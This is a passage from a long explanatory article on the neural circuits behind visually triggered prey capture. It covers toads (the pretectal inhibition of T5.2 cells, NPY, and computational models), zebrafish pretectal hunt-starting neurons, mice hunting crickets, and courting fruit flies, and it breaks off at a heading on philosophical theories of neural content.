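The route from the tectum's snapping area to the motor neurons probably includes at least one cell in between. The evidence is weakest for the link from T5.1 to T5.2. T5.2 cells might instead receive information about length from the same sources as T5.1 cells, without any contact between the two classes. T5.2 cells would respond in much the same way in either case. To test for a link, an experimenter could record from a T5.1 cell and a nearby T5.2 cell together, make the T5.1 cell fire, and see whether the T5.2 cell responds after a short, constant delay.

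### Neuropeptide Y

Some of the pretectum's inhibition seems to depend on neuropeptide Y (NPY), a signalling molecule that nerve cells release. In frogs, the NPY-containing fibres in the upper layers of the tectum come from pretectal areas on the same side of the brain. These areas match the places where Ewert's group recorded from TH3 and TH4 cells in toads. Stimulating the optic nerve produces a wave of excitation in the tectum, and applying NPY to the tectal surface makes the first wave smaller, as does stimulating the pretectum.

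Ewert suggests that NPY reduces the signal that retinal axon endings pass to tectal cells. In his hypothesis, NPY binds to Y2 receptors on an ending and causes more potassium to flow out of it. Arriving spikes then become smaller and admit less calcium, so the ending releases less glutamate, the transmitter that excites the tectal cell. Recordings from retinal axon endings, such as those of R2 cells, support one step of this hypothesis, since their spikes do become smaller under NPY.

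This mechanism would reduce the eye's input to the tectum, which is not quite what Ewert's scheme requires. Weaker retinal input should affect both T5.1 and T5.2 cells, yet only the T5.2 cells fire less as an antiworm gets taller. NPY therefore seems better suited to limiting excitation in general than to rejecting antiworms. Ewert allows that other inhibition may act on the tectal cells themselves, perhaps through GABA, a common inhibitory transmitter.

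Shoukfeh, Ahmed and Carr, in *Neurochemical Coding of a Behavioral Circuit Breaker*, looked for NPY and GABA in the Texas toad, *Bufo speciosus*. They found NPY fibres in every layer of the tectum, and NPY-containing cells in parts of the thalamus that respond to threatening stimuli. GABA was mainly in the deeper layers of the tectum. GABA there could act close to the bodies of T5.2 cells, but the staining does not show whether it comes from the pretectum or from cells within the tectum.

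Shoukfeh and colleagues also report that a Texas toad turns towards a worm, but not if it sees an antiworm at the same time. They compare this to a circuit breaker that stops the hunt when a threat appears. If the antiworm stops the hunt even when it is far from the worm, TH3 cells are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each covers only part of the visual field. TH4 cells would be better candidates. The presence of either substance doesn't show that the toad needs it to stop hunting. To test that, an experimenter would have to block the substance's receptors in the tectum and show the toad the worm and antiworm together again.

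Ewert reports that NPY weakens the transfer of signals from eye to tectum in both the common toad and the fire-bellied toad, and that other researchers have found pretectal cells containing NPY in turtles, pigeons, rats and humans. The chemistry evidently evolved long ago, but these other animals may not use it to tell prey from non-prey.

### A worked example

The core of Ewert's scheme fits in one line:

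T5.2 = max(0, a × T5.1 − b × TH3)

Each name stands for a firing rate, a is the strength of the excitation, and b is the strength of the inhibition. The max is there because a firing rate cannot be negative. The rates below are invented but roughly match the recordings, in which T5.1 cells respond to a large square much as they do to a worm of the same length, and TH3 cells respond most to the square.

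| Stimulus | T5.1 | TH3 | T5.2 when a = 1, b = 1 | T5.2 when a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Antiworm | 12 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Large square | 30 | 35 | 0 | 30 |

If the model toad turns whenever its T5.2 cells fire more than 10 spikes a second, it hunts only the worm when intact. Setting b to zero removes the pretectum's influence, and the model toad hunts all three objects, as Ewert's toads did after pretectal lesions. Its T5.2 cells also respond exactly as its T5.1 cells do, which agrees with recordings made after a knife cut separated the pretectum from the tectum.

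The equation subtracts one rate from another, but it sorts stimuli by a ratio. A T5.2 cell fires only if a × T5.1 is greater than b × TH3, or in other words if

T5.1 / TH3 > b / a

The ratio is 6 for the worm, 0.6 for the antiworm and about 0.86 for the square. A cell that can't divide could therefore still respond to the relation between length and height, which Ewert regards as the sign stimulus. Training or motivation might widen the prey category by lowering b. If b falls from 1 to 0.7, the square excites the T5.2 cell slightly but the antiworm still doesn't. Whether a real toad would accept large squares before antiworms depends on the actual firing rates.

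Ewert supposes that the predator-sensitive TH4 cells receive the same two inputs, but that both excite them. Adding the rates in the table gives 35 for the worm, 32 for the antiworm and 65 for the square. The same measurements of length and height can therefore help identify either prey or predators, depending on whether the next cell subtracts or adds them.

The equation leaves out some effects of the lesion. With b at zero, it gives 12 spikes a second for the antiworm, less than half the 30 for the worm, whereas Ewert describes the real cell's burst as extremely strong. After the lesion, the real cell also began to fire at rest, and its receptive field grew. These differences may arise partly because the pretectum also inhibits T5.1 cells, so removing it increases the excitation that reaches T5.2.

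Nor does the lesion show that the toad's brain subtracts. The inhibition might divide the excitation instead:

T5.2 = T5.1 / (1 + 0.2 × TH3)

With the rates in the table, this gives 15 for the worm, 2.4 for the antiworm and 3.75 for the square. The order is still right, and removing the inhibition again leaves T5.2 equal to T5.1. Division never silences the cell, but the one or two spikes a T5.2 cell fired in response to an antiworm are too few to rule out either formula. A better test would vary length and height independently and compare all the responses with each formula's predictions.

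### Three generations of models

Ewert and Werner von Seelen published a mathematical model of the scheme in 1974. They represented the retina, the pretectum and the tectum as two-dimensional networks and calculated how each should respond to the patterns used in the experiments. The calculated responses agreed well with the recordings. When they subtracted the pretectal network's output from the tectal network's, the result also described the toads' behaviour well.

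This went beyond the one-line equation, because the model started with a pattern moving across the retina instead of with given firing rates. Ewert and von Seelen concluded that such networks could in principle explain the behaviour known at the time. But fitting known results doesn't show that the toad uses the same calculation. The model also treated each region as a network, without specifying which types of tectal cell do the calculation.

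Francisco Cervantes-Pérez, Rolando Lara and Michael Arbib added those cell types in 1985. Wang and Arbib (1991), in *How does the toad's visual system discriminate different worm-like stimuli?*, describe the tectum in this model as an array of connected columns. Each column contains a large pear-shaped cell, a small pear-shaped cell, an inhibitory cell and a pyramidal cell, which alone sends output from the column. The activity m of the small pear-shaped cell follows the equation

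τ × dm/dt = −m + R2 + G − S − TH3

Here τ sets how quickly the cell responds. R2 is its input from the eye, G is excitation from a cluster of synapses within the column, and S is inhibition from the column's inhibitory cell. Without input, m decays to zero. With constant input, it settles at R2 + G − S − TH3, so the pretectum's input, TH3, is again subtracted.

Ewert's scheme places this subtraction at the T5.2 cell. In the column model, TH3 also inhibits the small pear-shaped cell, which helps to excite the pyramidal cell. A pretectal lesion would raise the output cell's firing in either case, so Ewert's recordings from T5.2 cells cannot show at which stage the inhibition acts. Recording from small pear-shaped cells before and after a lesion could show whether it also acts on them.

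The 1985 model covered responses to squares as well as stripes. A later version by Bill Betts concentrated on worms and antiworms and left out the input from R4 cells. The column model assumed that its small pear-shaped cells had only local connections, but a tracing study in frogs found that such cells send axons to the anterior thalamus, in front of the pretectum. Wang and Arbib suggest there may be two subtypes, one that helps to start the hunt and one that relays information forwards.

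Wang and Arbib's own model deals with finer distinctions among objects that all count as prey. Eight wormlike patterns of the same length and height can be ranked by how well they revive hunting in a habituated toad. A toad habituated to one pattern resumes hunting when shown a higher-ranked pattern, but not a lower-ranked one. Wang and Arbib proposed that the ranking reflects how strongly each pattern excites a single class of cell. If the toad responded only to the number of points at which two patterns differ, each pattern should revive hunting equally well after the other.

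Wang and Arbib simulated about 100,000 cells. A grid of 140 by 140 receptors covered 70 degrees of the visual field in each direction and fed grids of R2, R3 and R4 ganglion cells, which they matched to recordings from toads before simulating the ranking. R2 cells excited a set of hypothetical cells in the anterior thalamus by way of the tectum, and R3 cells inhibited them. The hypothetical cells' average firing rates reproduced the ranking, except for a weak preference between two patterns on the same level.

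The model also explains why a black triangle moving point-first ranks above its mirror image. R3 cells respond mainly to a change from white to black, which a black shape causes at its leading edge, so the triangle moving flat side first produces more inhibition. The order should reverse for white shapes on black, and it did when Wang and Ewert tested toads with white triangles.

One of the model's predictions about size was wrong. When Wang and Arbib halved the patterns to 10 by 2.5 millimetres, the model ranked a rectangle above the point-first triangle, because the smaller shapes fitted differently into the R2 cells' receptive fields. In Wang and Ewert's experiment, toads still preferred the triangle. The model's lack of size constancy cannot explain the failure. The large and small patterns moved at the same distance from the toad, so the small ones were half as large in degrees as well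 as in millimetres.

For each prediction, Wang and Ewert tested one of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns. Even so, correctly predicting a reversal is stronger evidence than fitting a ranking that the modellers already knew. The successful prediction supports the proposed role of R3 cells more than the location of the hypothetical cells, since nobody had recorded cells with these responses in the anterior thalamus. Because Wang and Arbib did not address how toads tell prey from non-prey, neither result tests whether TH3 inhibits T5.2.

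Artificial networks based on toad vision have also been used in a robot arm that sorted objects on a moving conveyor belt. This shows that such a design can sort moving objects, whether or not the toad's brain works the same way.

### Separate channels to the hindbrain

In 1994, Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who studied salamanders, proposed a different arrangement, in which each type of retinal ganglion cell largely determines the responses of one type of tectal cell. One type of tectal cell would signal an object's size and contrast, another its movement, and another changes in overall light level. Each type would have its own pathway to the hindbrain, and the information would be combined only there. No tectal cell would need to be selective for prey, because recognition would depend on activity across a population of cells.

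Dicke and Roth based their case on three anatomical findings. They recorded from inside tectal cells, stimulated the optic nerve, filled the cells with the tracer biocytin, and found three types with distinct shapes. The cells' axons took three routes to the hindbrain and spinal cord, one crossing to the other side and two staying on the same side. The cells' dendrites branched in three layers of the tectum, which Dicke and Roth matched to the endings of three types of ganglion cell. They thought this arrangement applied to amphibians in general.

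Ewert replied in 1997 that the layers are not as separate as this account requires. The endings of different ganglion cells overlap, and some tectal cells, such as the stained T5.1 cell, have dendrites that cross several layers. He added that at least seven types of tectal cell send axons to the toad's motor regions, and that the responses of all of them contain information about size, contrast and movement. He argued that three channels dominated by the retina could not account for the range of behaviour that vision releases in amphibians. The proposal also left out the pretectum's influence on the tectum.

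Overlapping dendrites are only moderately good evidence for Ewert's account, because they show only that information could converge. Separate dendrites likewise show only that it could be kept apart. Electrical stimulation of the optic nerve is also a poor way to choose between the accounts, because it excites many kinds of ganglion cell together and reveals little about what a tectal cell responds to when the animal sees prey.

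Recordings from T5.2 cells provide more direct evidence on the dispute. These cells respond differently to worm and antiworm, and their axons run to the hindbrain, so in the toad at least some of the sorting happens before information gets there. Pretectal lesions abolish this difference in response, which is hard to explain if each cell merely passes on the signal of one type of ganglion cell. Strictly separate channels are therefore unlikely in the common toad, though salamanders could still have them. An experimenter could test this by showing salamanders worms and antiworms while recording from cells whose axons run to the hindbrain, and checking whether any cell's responses match the animal's preference.

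Ewert accepted that a few fast channels might exist. R4 cells, which respond to dimming, might act on hindbrain cells with little processing in between and so startle the toad when a shadow falls on it. He also agreed that different tectal signals come together in the hindbrain. He disagreed with Dicke and Roth about how much the tectum and pretectum combine signals before they reach the hindbrain.

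### Codes and commands

Ewert calls the combined signals a "sensorimotor code". T5.2 cells might signal that an object is preylike while T1.3 cells, which respond to objects close in front of both eyes, signal that it is within reach. Together they could release a snap. To release a turn, T5.2 cells might act with cells that relate the prey's position to that of the toad's body, although Ewert describes the latter as hypothetical. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* calls such combinations "command releasing systems".

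The review appeared with commentaries by other researchers, including Comer's (1987) "Sensorimotor functions: What is a command, that a code may yield it?" Physiologists often reserve the term "command neuron" for a cell whose activity is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Ewert's scheme does not require any single cell to meet that standard. If T5.2 cells fire in the same way before a turn and before a snap, their firing does not specify either movement. The choice depends on how the hindbrain decodes the whole combination of signals, which Ewert wrote in 1997 was still unknown.

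Some hindbrain neurons also respond best to preylike stimuli, and their dendrites spread widely enough to collect signals from many sources. The hindbrain may therefore contribute to the decision to snap, and Ewert's evidence doesn't rule this out. The word "command" can wrongly suggest that the decision is complete when the signal leaves the tectum.

David Ingle, another of the commentators, reported in 1973 that pretectal lesions in frogs release tectal neurons from inhibition, which independently supports that part of Ewert's scheme. He also suggested how the pretectum might guide a toad around a fence with prey behind it. Pretectal cells called TH10 respond to large stationary objects. If they inhibit T5.2 cells in the part of the tectal map that the fence covers, activity just outside that part could turn the toad towards the gap. This would explain why toads with pretectal lesions walk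 into the fence, although their poor judgement of distance might be enough to explain it.

Few studies of amphibians since 2015 seem to have tested these connections. The most useful experiment would be to silence only the pretectum's TH3 cells while recording from T5.2 cells and observing whether the toad hunts an antiworm.

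## Identified circuits in zebrafish, mice and flies

To silence only the TH3 cells, an experimenter would need to target one type of neuron without affecting its neighbours. Genetic methods make this possible in zebrafish, mice and fruit flies. Researchers breed animals in which a chosen set of neurons produces a foreign protein that makes the neurons visible or lets the experimenter control them.

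In calcium imaging, the neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into an active cell. A microscope can follow thousands of cells this way, although the glow changes much more slowly than the cells fire. In optogenetics, the neurons make a protein that causes them to fire in response to light. In laser ablation, the experimenter destroys a labelled cell or bundle of axons with a focused laser. With all three methods, an experimenter can watch a type of cell, switch it on and remove it, and so test for correlation, sufficiency and necessity.

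Larval zebrafish suit these methods because they are transparent and start hunting about five days after fertilisation. They eat paramecia, single-celled organisms a fraction of a millimetre long. A hunt begins when both eyes swing inwards, which larvae rarely do at other times. The larva then bends its tail into a J shape to turn towards the prey, swims closer in short bouts and strikes. A larva held in agarose gel, with its eyes and tail free, makes the same opening movements when a small spot crosses a screen. As in toads, a cue triggers the hunt. *Prey capture in zebrafish larvae serves as a model* describes a larva that turns towards a small air bubble and converges its eyes on it.

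### Retinal axons tuned to small spots

In *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues (2014) showed larvae white dots moving across a black screen. They trained a computer program to tell hunting swims from ordinary ones by tail movements, and measured how much of each trial a larva spent hunting. Larvae hunted most when the dot was 3 degrees across and moved at 90 degrees a second. They hunted much less when it was 10 degrees across, and very little when it moved slower than 12 or faster than 360 degrees a second.

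The axons of a zebrafish's retinal ganglion cells end in ten areas, of which the tectum is the largest. Semmelhack and colleagues imaged the axons in eight of the others while showing the most effective dot. Only the axons in AF7, a small area in the pretectum, responded strongly. They responded most to dots 2 to 3 degrees across and much less to dots above 6 degrees, and their response was strongest at a speed of 90 degrees a second. Their tuning matched the larvae's hunting except at the highest speeds, where the axons still responded weakly but the larvae hardly hunted. Live paramecia also excited the AF7 axons.

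The team then destroyed the axon endings in AF7 on both sides of the brain in 14 larvae, which reduced the time they spent hunting paramecia to 40 per cent of its previous level. In 15 other larvae, destroying a similar amount of a neighbouring area, AF9, did not reduce hunting but did weaken their tendency to swim along with moving stripes. The AF7 ablation left that tendency intact, so general damage to vision cannot explain the loss of hunting.

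All 19 AF7 axons that the team traced also had a branch in the top layer of the tectum. The ablation seemed to spare this branch, and tectal cells still responded to small dots, although the published example covers only six cells in one larva. If this holds generally, tectal responses to prey-like spots are not enough for normal hunting.

In *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit*, Förster, Helmbrecht and colleagues (2020) cut the axon branches that run from AF7 to the tectum. In the two fish they tested, far fewer tectal cells then responded to a 5-degree dot, but no fewer responded to an expanding disc that simulated an approaching object. The tectal cells' response to small dots evidently depends on these axons.

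### Combinations of features in the tectum

Bianco and Engert (2015), in *Visuomotor Transformations Underlying Hunting Behavior in Zebrafish*, tested how features of a spot combine. They used 16 spots, made from two directions of movement, two speeds, two sizes (3.5 and 13.2 degrees) and two polarities (dark on bright or bright on dark). They then fitted a model to the 361 hunting responses of 48 larvae. The model predicts the odds of a hunt, meaning the probability that the larva hunts divided by the probability that it does not:

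odds = k × 3.8 (if large) × 6.5 (if dark) × 2.5 (if large, dark and fast)

Here k is the odds that a small, bright spot starts a hunt. The odds for a large, dark, fast spot are about 62 times as high. The most effective spots started a hunt in only 5 to 10 per cent of presentations, so by this model a small, bright spot should start one in fewer than 1 presentation in 500. Speed improves the odds only when the spot is also large and dark, so the effect of one feature depends on the others, as with the toad's stripes.

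In the tectum, Bianco and Engert found cells that preferred large, dark spots, and some of these cells also preferred fast-moving spots. Most responded to the combination of features rather than adding separate responses to size and darkness. With invented numbers, a cell that adds might give a response of 10 to a large bright spot, 10 to a small dark one and 20 to a large dark one, while a cell tuned to the combination might give 1, 1 and 20. A model that included combinations predicted responses better than one without them for 86 per cent of the cells and patches of tissue they selected. The match with the larvae's own preferences is expected because Bianco and Engert had searched for responses that resembled them, although the search could have found none.

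A white dot 3 degrees across worked best for Semmelhack and colleagues, while a dark spot more than four times as wide worked best for Bianco and Engert. The larger size surprised Bianco and Engert, because larvae in their earlier work had turned away from spots of 10 degrees or more. They suggest that screen distance matters, since a spot on a nearby screen is physically smaller than one covering the same angle on a distant screen.

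In *From perception to behavior*, a review of the zebrafish hunting circuit, Zhu and Goodhill (2023) note that paramecia scatter ultraviolet light and so look bright against a dark background to a larva. The preference for dark spots therefore isn't obviously more natural than a preference for bright ones. The best size and contrast seem to depend partly on the apparatus, so a single figure from one experiment doesn't reliably describe what zebrafish treat as prey.

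Prey also covers a larger angle as the larva approaches it. An organism a quarter of a millimetre long covers about 5 degrees from 3 millimetres away but about 28 degrees from half a millimetre. Förster and colleagues found that the tectum's layout suits this change. Cells that respond to a 5-degree dot tend to lie towards the back of the tectum, which represents the sides of the visual field, where a larva often first sees its prey. Those that respond to a 30-degree dot tend to lie towards the front, which represents the area straight ahead, where the prey is just before the strike. A larva might therefore use different cells at different stages of a hunt.

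The team destroyed 3 to 15 of the large-dot cells in the right tectum, which contains roughly 5,800 cells. The larvae then spent less time hunting, and more of their opening turns went to the right. This fits a loss of prey detection on the left, the side of the visual field that the right tectum covers. Destroying cells that had not responded to any of the stimuli had no such effect.

Destroying small-dot cells had no significant effect either, but this doesn't show that larvae can hunt without them. Förster and colleagues explain that each cell responds to only a small part of the visual field, so a larva that loses a few still has working cells for most of it.

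### Detecting a spot and starting a hunt

A larva ignores even the most effective spot most of the time, so an experimenter can show it the same spot repeatedly and compare the trials in which it hunts with those in which it doesn't. A cell that helps to start the hunt should be more active when the larva hunts, whereas a cell that only detects the spot should respond equally in both kinds of trial.

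Bianco and Engert found small groups of neighbouring tectal cells that became active before the eyes converged, typically about 1.7 seconds before. Many of these cells showed no detectable response to the same spot when the larva did not hunt. On average, each group included fewer than one of the cells tuned to combinations of features, which suggests that the cells that detect the spot are mostly not the ones that start the hunt. However, they found these groups before only 30 of 304 eye convergences and estimated that about a fifth of the groups were false positives. The microscope imaged one thin layer at a time, so it could easily have missed other groups.

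Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, imaged a larger part of the brain, including the pretectum, and recorded more than 180,000 neurons in eight larvae. They gave each neuron a hunting index:

hunting index = average of (activity when the larva hunts − activity at the same time in trials with the same spot but no hunt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cell's activity reaches 10 whenever a spot passes, whether or not the larva hunts. Its index is 10 − 10 = 0. If another cell's activity reaches 9 when the larva hunts and 1 when it does not, its index is 9 − 1 = 8. The subtraction removes any response that the spot itself causes.

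Antinucci and colleagues found groups of cells that responded to small moving spots whether or not the larva hunted. Four other groups were active when the larva converged its eyes but responded only weakly to the spots in other trials. Both kinds of cells lay close together in the pretectum around AF7, so a large electrode or lesion there would probably affect both.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these animals that detecting a cue and deciding to act on it can involve different neurons. A toad's T5.2 cell combines the two to some extent, since its firing depends on both the shape of the stripe and the toad's readiness to hunt. The separation is also incomplete in zebrafish, where more than three-quarters of the cells in the tectal groups that became active before a hunt also responded to at least one of the visual stimuli.

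Other recordings also suggest that the tuning of sensory cells does not by itself predict what a larva will do. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* (Muto, 2017) reports pretectal activity in a larva that had a paramecium nearby but did not converge its eyes. *Eat, flee, freeze*, a 2025 commentary, discusses recordings by Zhao, Tong and colleagues of larvae that hunted in response to one kind of stimulus and froze in response to another. Many sensory cells responded to both stimuli, but the cells active during hunting were largely distinct from those active during freezing.

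The commentary also points out that this approach does not prove causality. The hunting index has the same limitation, because it covers the second before and the second after the eyes converge. A cell that became active only after this movement, perhaps because it received a copy of the command, could still score highly. An experimenter has to switch such cells on to find out whether they start hunts.

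### Starting a hunt with a single neuron

For this test, Antinucci and colleagues used a zebrafish strain in which a genetic label marks a small set of pretectal cells near AF7. These cells hardly responded to the spots, and about a quarter of those the team could classify were active at the start of hunts. The team injected DNA into embryos to produce larvae in which only one of the labelled pretectal cells made the light-sensitive protein. They then let the larvae swim freely in a dish with no prey and switched on a blue light for seven seconds at a time.

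In 23 of 70 larvae, stimulating the one cell started a hunt. The eyes converged, the tail bent to one side, and the larva made a series of hunting swims. Some hunts ended with the larva striking and opening its jaw. The light triggered a hunt in about 18 per cent of trials in these larvae, and they never hunted in trials without it. None of the 16 larvae without the protein hunted when the light came on, so the larvae were not simply reacting to seeing the light. The team later imaged six of the cells that had triggered hunts while the larvae watched moving spots, and all six were active at the start of visually triggered hunts.

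Activating pretectal cells with light avoids the main weakness of electrically stimulating the toad's tectum, which excites many types of cell together. The artificial hunts differed from real ones in that they usually began about four seconds after the light came on and the turns were fairly small. Antinucci and colleagues suggest that the pretectal cell starts the hunting programme while the tectum normally supplies the direction, which it could not do here because no prey was in view.

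Stimulating all the labelled pretectal cells on one side at once made the eyes converge in 55 per cent of trials, after only about 80 milliseconds. This suggests that a group of cells normally starts the hunt. But the light was nearly 50 times as intense as in the main single-cell experiment, so the number of cells may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller test with brighter light on single cells, one blind larva still took more than two seconds on average to respond.

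Removing about 90 per cent of the labelled cells made larvae start fewer hunts, pursue prey for less time and eat fewer paramecia. The larvae still swam at normal speed and escaped from looming objects. But the ablation also removed cells other than those that start hunts. More than half of the labelled cells that the team could classify were active during ordinary eye movements in which both eyes turn the same way. Losing those cells might have made hunting harder for a different reason.

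Antinucci and colleagues call these pretectal neurons a command system, meaning cells that are active when a behaviour occurs and can trigger it, even if the animal can perform it without some of them. The evidence fits this definition well, but it does not show that every natural hunt begins with these cells, since larvae still hunted after the ablation, perhaps using the few that survived.

### Why the pretectum restrains toads but starts hunts in fish

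The zebrafish results seem to contradict the work on toads, in which pretectal damage releases hunting. The experiments may have affected different cells, since the pretectum contains several nuclei (clusters of neurons). Semmelhack and colleagues identify AF7 with the parvocellular superficial pretectal nucleus, while Antinucci and colleagues place some of their hunt-starting cells in the accessory pretectal nucleus. Neither study matches its nucleus to the area where Ewert recorded TH3 cells. Anatomists also disagree about whether the parvocellular nucleus corresponds to part of the mammalian thalamus. The shared name "pretectum" is therefore weak evidence that cells in a toad and a fish descend from the same ancestral type.

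Zebrafish stopped capturing prey after pretectal ablation in Muto's experiments, but toads still hunt after a large pretectal lesion. Both animals might have pretectal cells that restrain hunting and others that start it, but this can't fully explain the difference, because a large lesion in a toad should destroy both kinds. If toads do have hunt-starting cells in the pretectum, they can evidently hunt without them.

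Toads and larval zebrafish may instead send the signal to hunt along different routes. T5.2 cells in the toad's tectum have axons that run directly to the hindbrain. In larval zebrafish, light aimed at the front of the tectum can also trigger hunting, but Antinucci and colleagues found that it did so much less often after they removed the labelled pretectal cells. This suggests that the tectum starts a hunt partly through the pretectum. Some of the pretectal cells send axons to the opposite side of the hindbrain, which would provide a route to the muscles.

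Semmelhack and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because toads select long objects moving lengthwise, while zebrafish select small round ones. That might explain why a toad needs inhibition that grows with an object's height. But a zebrafish also has to avoid hunting large objects, so it should need some inhibition too. According to Zhu and Goodhill, inhibitory cells near the surface of the tectum suppress its responses when a stimulus fills the visual field. Zebrafish may therefore produce within the tectum some of the inhibition that toads get from the pretectum.

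It is uncertain whether the pretectal cells that project to the fish's tectum excite it. Zhu and Goodhill describe the input as excitatory, but Semmelhack and colleagues did not know which transmitter their cells released. Stimulating such a cell can start a hunt, but an inhibitory cell could have the same effect by silencing other inhibitory cells. If the fish's cells are inhibitory, the contrast between excitatory input in fish and inhibitory input in toads might not hold at individual synapses.

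The animals also differed in age, as Ewert worked with adult toads and the zebrafish were about a week old. When Antinucci and colleagues examined the brains of four three-month-old fish, they found only eight labelled cells in the pretectum. The others may have died, moved or simply stopped making the label, so the larval results may not apply to adult zebrafish.

Two experiments would narrow these possibilities. In zebrafish, researchers could look for pretectal cells that respond to large objects, and test whether larvae hunt such objects after losing those cells. In toads, they could stimulate single pretectal cells instead of whole areas, and test whether any one cell can start a hunt.

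### Mice hunting crickets

Mice also hunt by sight, and laboratory mice readily learn to chase crickets. W3 cells in the mouse retina respond to small moving objects. In *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe them as a type of "bug detector" but consider the evidence inadequate to show what the cells do in hunting.

In the original study, Yifeng Zhang, In-Jung Kim, Joshua Sanes and Markus Meister (2012) found that W3 cells respond to small moving objects only when the background is featureless or still. They suggested that the cells warn the mouse of predators overhead, because a distant bird against the sky meets those conditions. This is another reason to be careful with the name, since the same tuning could help a mouse catch an insect or escape from a hawk, and recordings from the cell cannot show which of these it does.

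The evidence is better for two types of cell in the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum. Wide-field neurons respond to small objects moving anywhere within a large region, while narrow-field neurons respond within a small region and most strongly to movement in one direction. Jennifer Hoy, Hannah Bishop and Cristopher Niell (2019) silenced each type in mice that were hunting crickets, using a drug that acts only on cells with an engineered receptor. Mice with silenced wide-field neurons were slower to detect crickets and less likely to approach them from a distance. Those with silenced narrow-field neurons aimed less accurately during the chase and started fewer approaches. Silencing a third type, which other researchers had linked to fear, did not impair hunting.

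These results fit the cells' receptive fields, since a cell that responds across a large region can signal that something small is moving but not exactly where, while a cell with a small field can provide its position. The two types' roles in detecting and aiming are not completely separate, because both affected how often mice started an approach. This division also differs from the one in zebrafish between detecting a spot and starting a hunt, because both mouse cell types respond to visual stimuli.

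Stimulating several circuits further along the pathway makes mice hunt more vigorously. Antinucci and colleagues point out that many of these experiments worked only when prey or a prey-like object was present. Stimulating two pathways that involve the zona incerta, a region beneath the thalamus, produced hunting movements without prey, but only a limited set. Most of these circuits are therefore more like the toad's striatum, which can make an inattentive toad hunt prey already in view, than like the zebrafish's pretectal cells.

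According to Zhao and colleagues, neurons in the zona incerta respond to the sight, sound and touch of prey, and mice find activation of these neurons rewarding. This suggests that the neurons play a role in motivation, but their effect on hunting is hard to separate from their effect on reward. A mouse might attack an insect more often because activation makes attacking more attractive, or because it makes anything nearby more attractive.

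### Hunger in zebrafish

Hunger changes how zebrafish larvae respond to the same object. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* reviews experiments by Alessandro Filosa and colleagues (2016) in which larvae saw objects that could be food or a threat. Well-fed larvae tended to avoid them, while hungry ones were more likely to approach. Eating activated the larvae's hormonal stress system, and a mutation that made this system more active caused larvae to behave as though they had eaten. Going without food increased the activity of neurons that release serotonin.

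*The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish* (Puvvada, Hladnik and colleagues, 2026) describes another influence, from cells in the hypothalamus that signal that an animal has eaten. These cells send axons to the tectum, where many cells have a receptor for the substance the axons release. When the researchers gave hungry larvae a drug that activates the receptor, the larvae avoided small dots more, as fed larvae do. Their tectal cells also responded less to small dots and more to large ones.

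The other results don't support the idea that a meal stops a larva from detecting prey. The drug mainly increased avoidance and had little effect on how often larvae approached. Disrupting the receptor in the tectal cells of fed larvae made them avoid live paramecia less, but they did not eat significantly more. Blocking the receptor throughout the body did make fed larvae eat more. Hunger therefore seems to affect avoidance through the tectum and eating at least partly through other parts of the brain.

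The hypothalamic axons did not reach AF7 or the area near it, where Antinucci and colleagues found cells that start hunts. This may be why disrupting the receptor in the tectum changed avoidance without changing how much the larvae ate. But the strain Puvvada and colleagues used also disrupted the receptor in some forebrain cells, so they could not attribute the change in avoidance entirely to the tectum.

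The relation between tectal tuning and behaviour is also less simple than the drug experiment suggests. Activating the receptor shifted the cells' preference towards larger dots, but disrupting it did not shift the preference towards smaller ones. Disrupting it instead weakened the cells' responses, especially to small dots, even though the larvae became less inclined to avoid them. The affected cells include both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which an average over all tectal cells would not distinguish. Puvvada and colleagues suggest that reduced activity in the inhibitory neurons might explain the change.

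### Arousal in courting flies

Male fruit flies follow females by sight, and sexually aroused males also follow a small moving spot on a screen. Like the cardboard shown to toads, the spot need not look much like the animal it stands in for.

Inês Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) studied LC10 neurons, which carry signals from the fly's visual system to the central brain. The neurons responded best to small moving objects. When the researchers silenced them, males could not turn towards a female properly or stay close to her. Activating the neurons on one side made males turn to that side and extend the wing on that side, as they do when they sing to a female. The researchers therefore tested tuning, necessity and sufficiency for the same group of cells, which no one had done for the frog's convexity detectors.

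The effect of LC10 neurons depends on P1 neurons, which only males have and which put the fly in a state of sexual arousal when active. Ribeiro and colleagues found that activating LC10 neurons was better at making a male extend his wing when his P1 neurons were also active. Tom Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2021) then recorded from one type of LC10 neuron, LC10a, while males walked on a ball and courted a moving spot. The cells responded more strongly to the spot when the male was courting. P1 activity also rose and fell with the intensity of his pursuit.

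A simple way to describe this is

steering signal = arousal × LC10a response to the spot

A male with near-zero arousal ignores the spot wherever it goes, but a highly aroused male turns toward it, whether it is on his left or right. P1 activity can therefore control whether and how strongly he pursues, while the two sides of the LC10a pathway supply the direction. Describing this as multiplication only summarizes the results, because the fly's arousal affects the LC10a response itself and not just a later stage.

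In the fly, arousal changes the activity of LC10a neurons, which detect moving objects, whereas some of the zebrafish's visual cells respond to a spot in much the same way whether or not the larva hunts. A researcher who recorded from LC10a neurons only in unaroused males could easily underestimate their contribution to courtship.

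## Whether the cells represent prey or a moving shape

A male fly that follows a spot on a screen seems to have mistaken it for a female, and a toad that snaps at cardboard seems to have mistaken it for prey. The firing of the toad's T5.2 cells is less clearly a mistake. It is inaccurate if it represents prey, but accurate if it represents a small object moving lengthwise. In the second case, the toad gets no food because not everything that moves this way is edible.

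Philosophers call what a signal is about its *content*. The content determines when the signal is correct and when it is an error. Many philosophers think a state that could never be in error would not represent anything, as Karen Neander, who wrote extensively on the toad, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Anyone who claims that T5.2 cells represent something should therefore be able to describe a case in which their firing would be wrong.

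### Where the readings disagree

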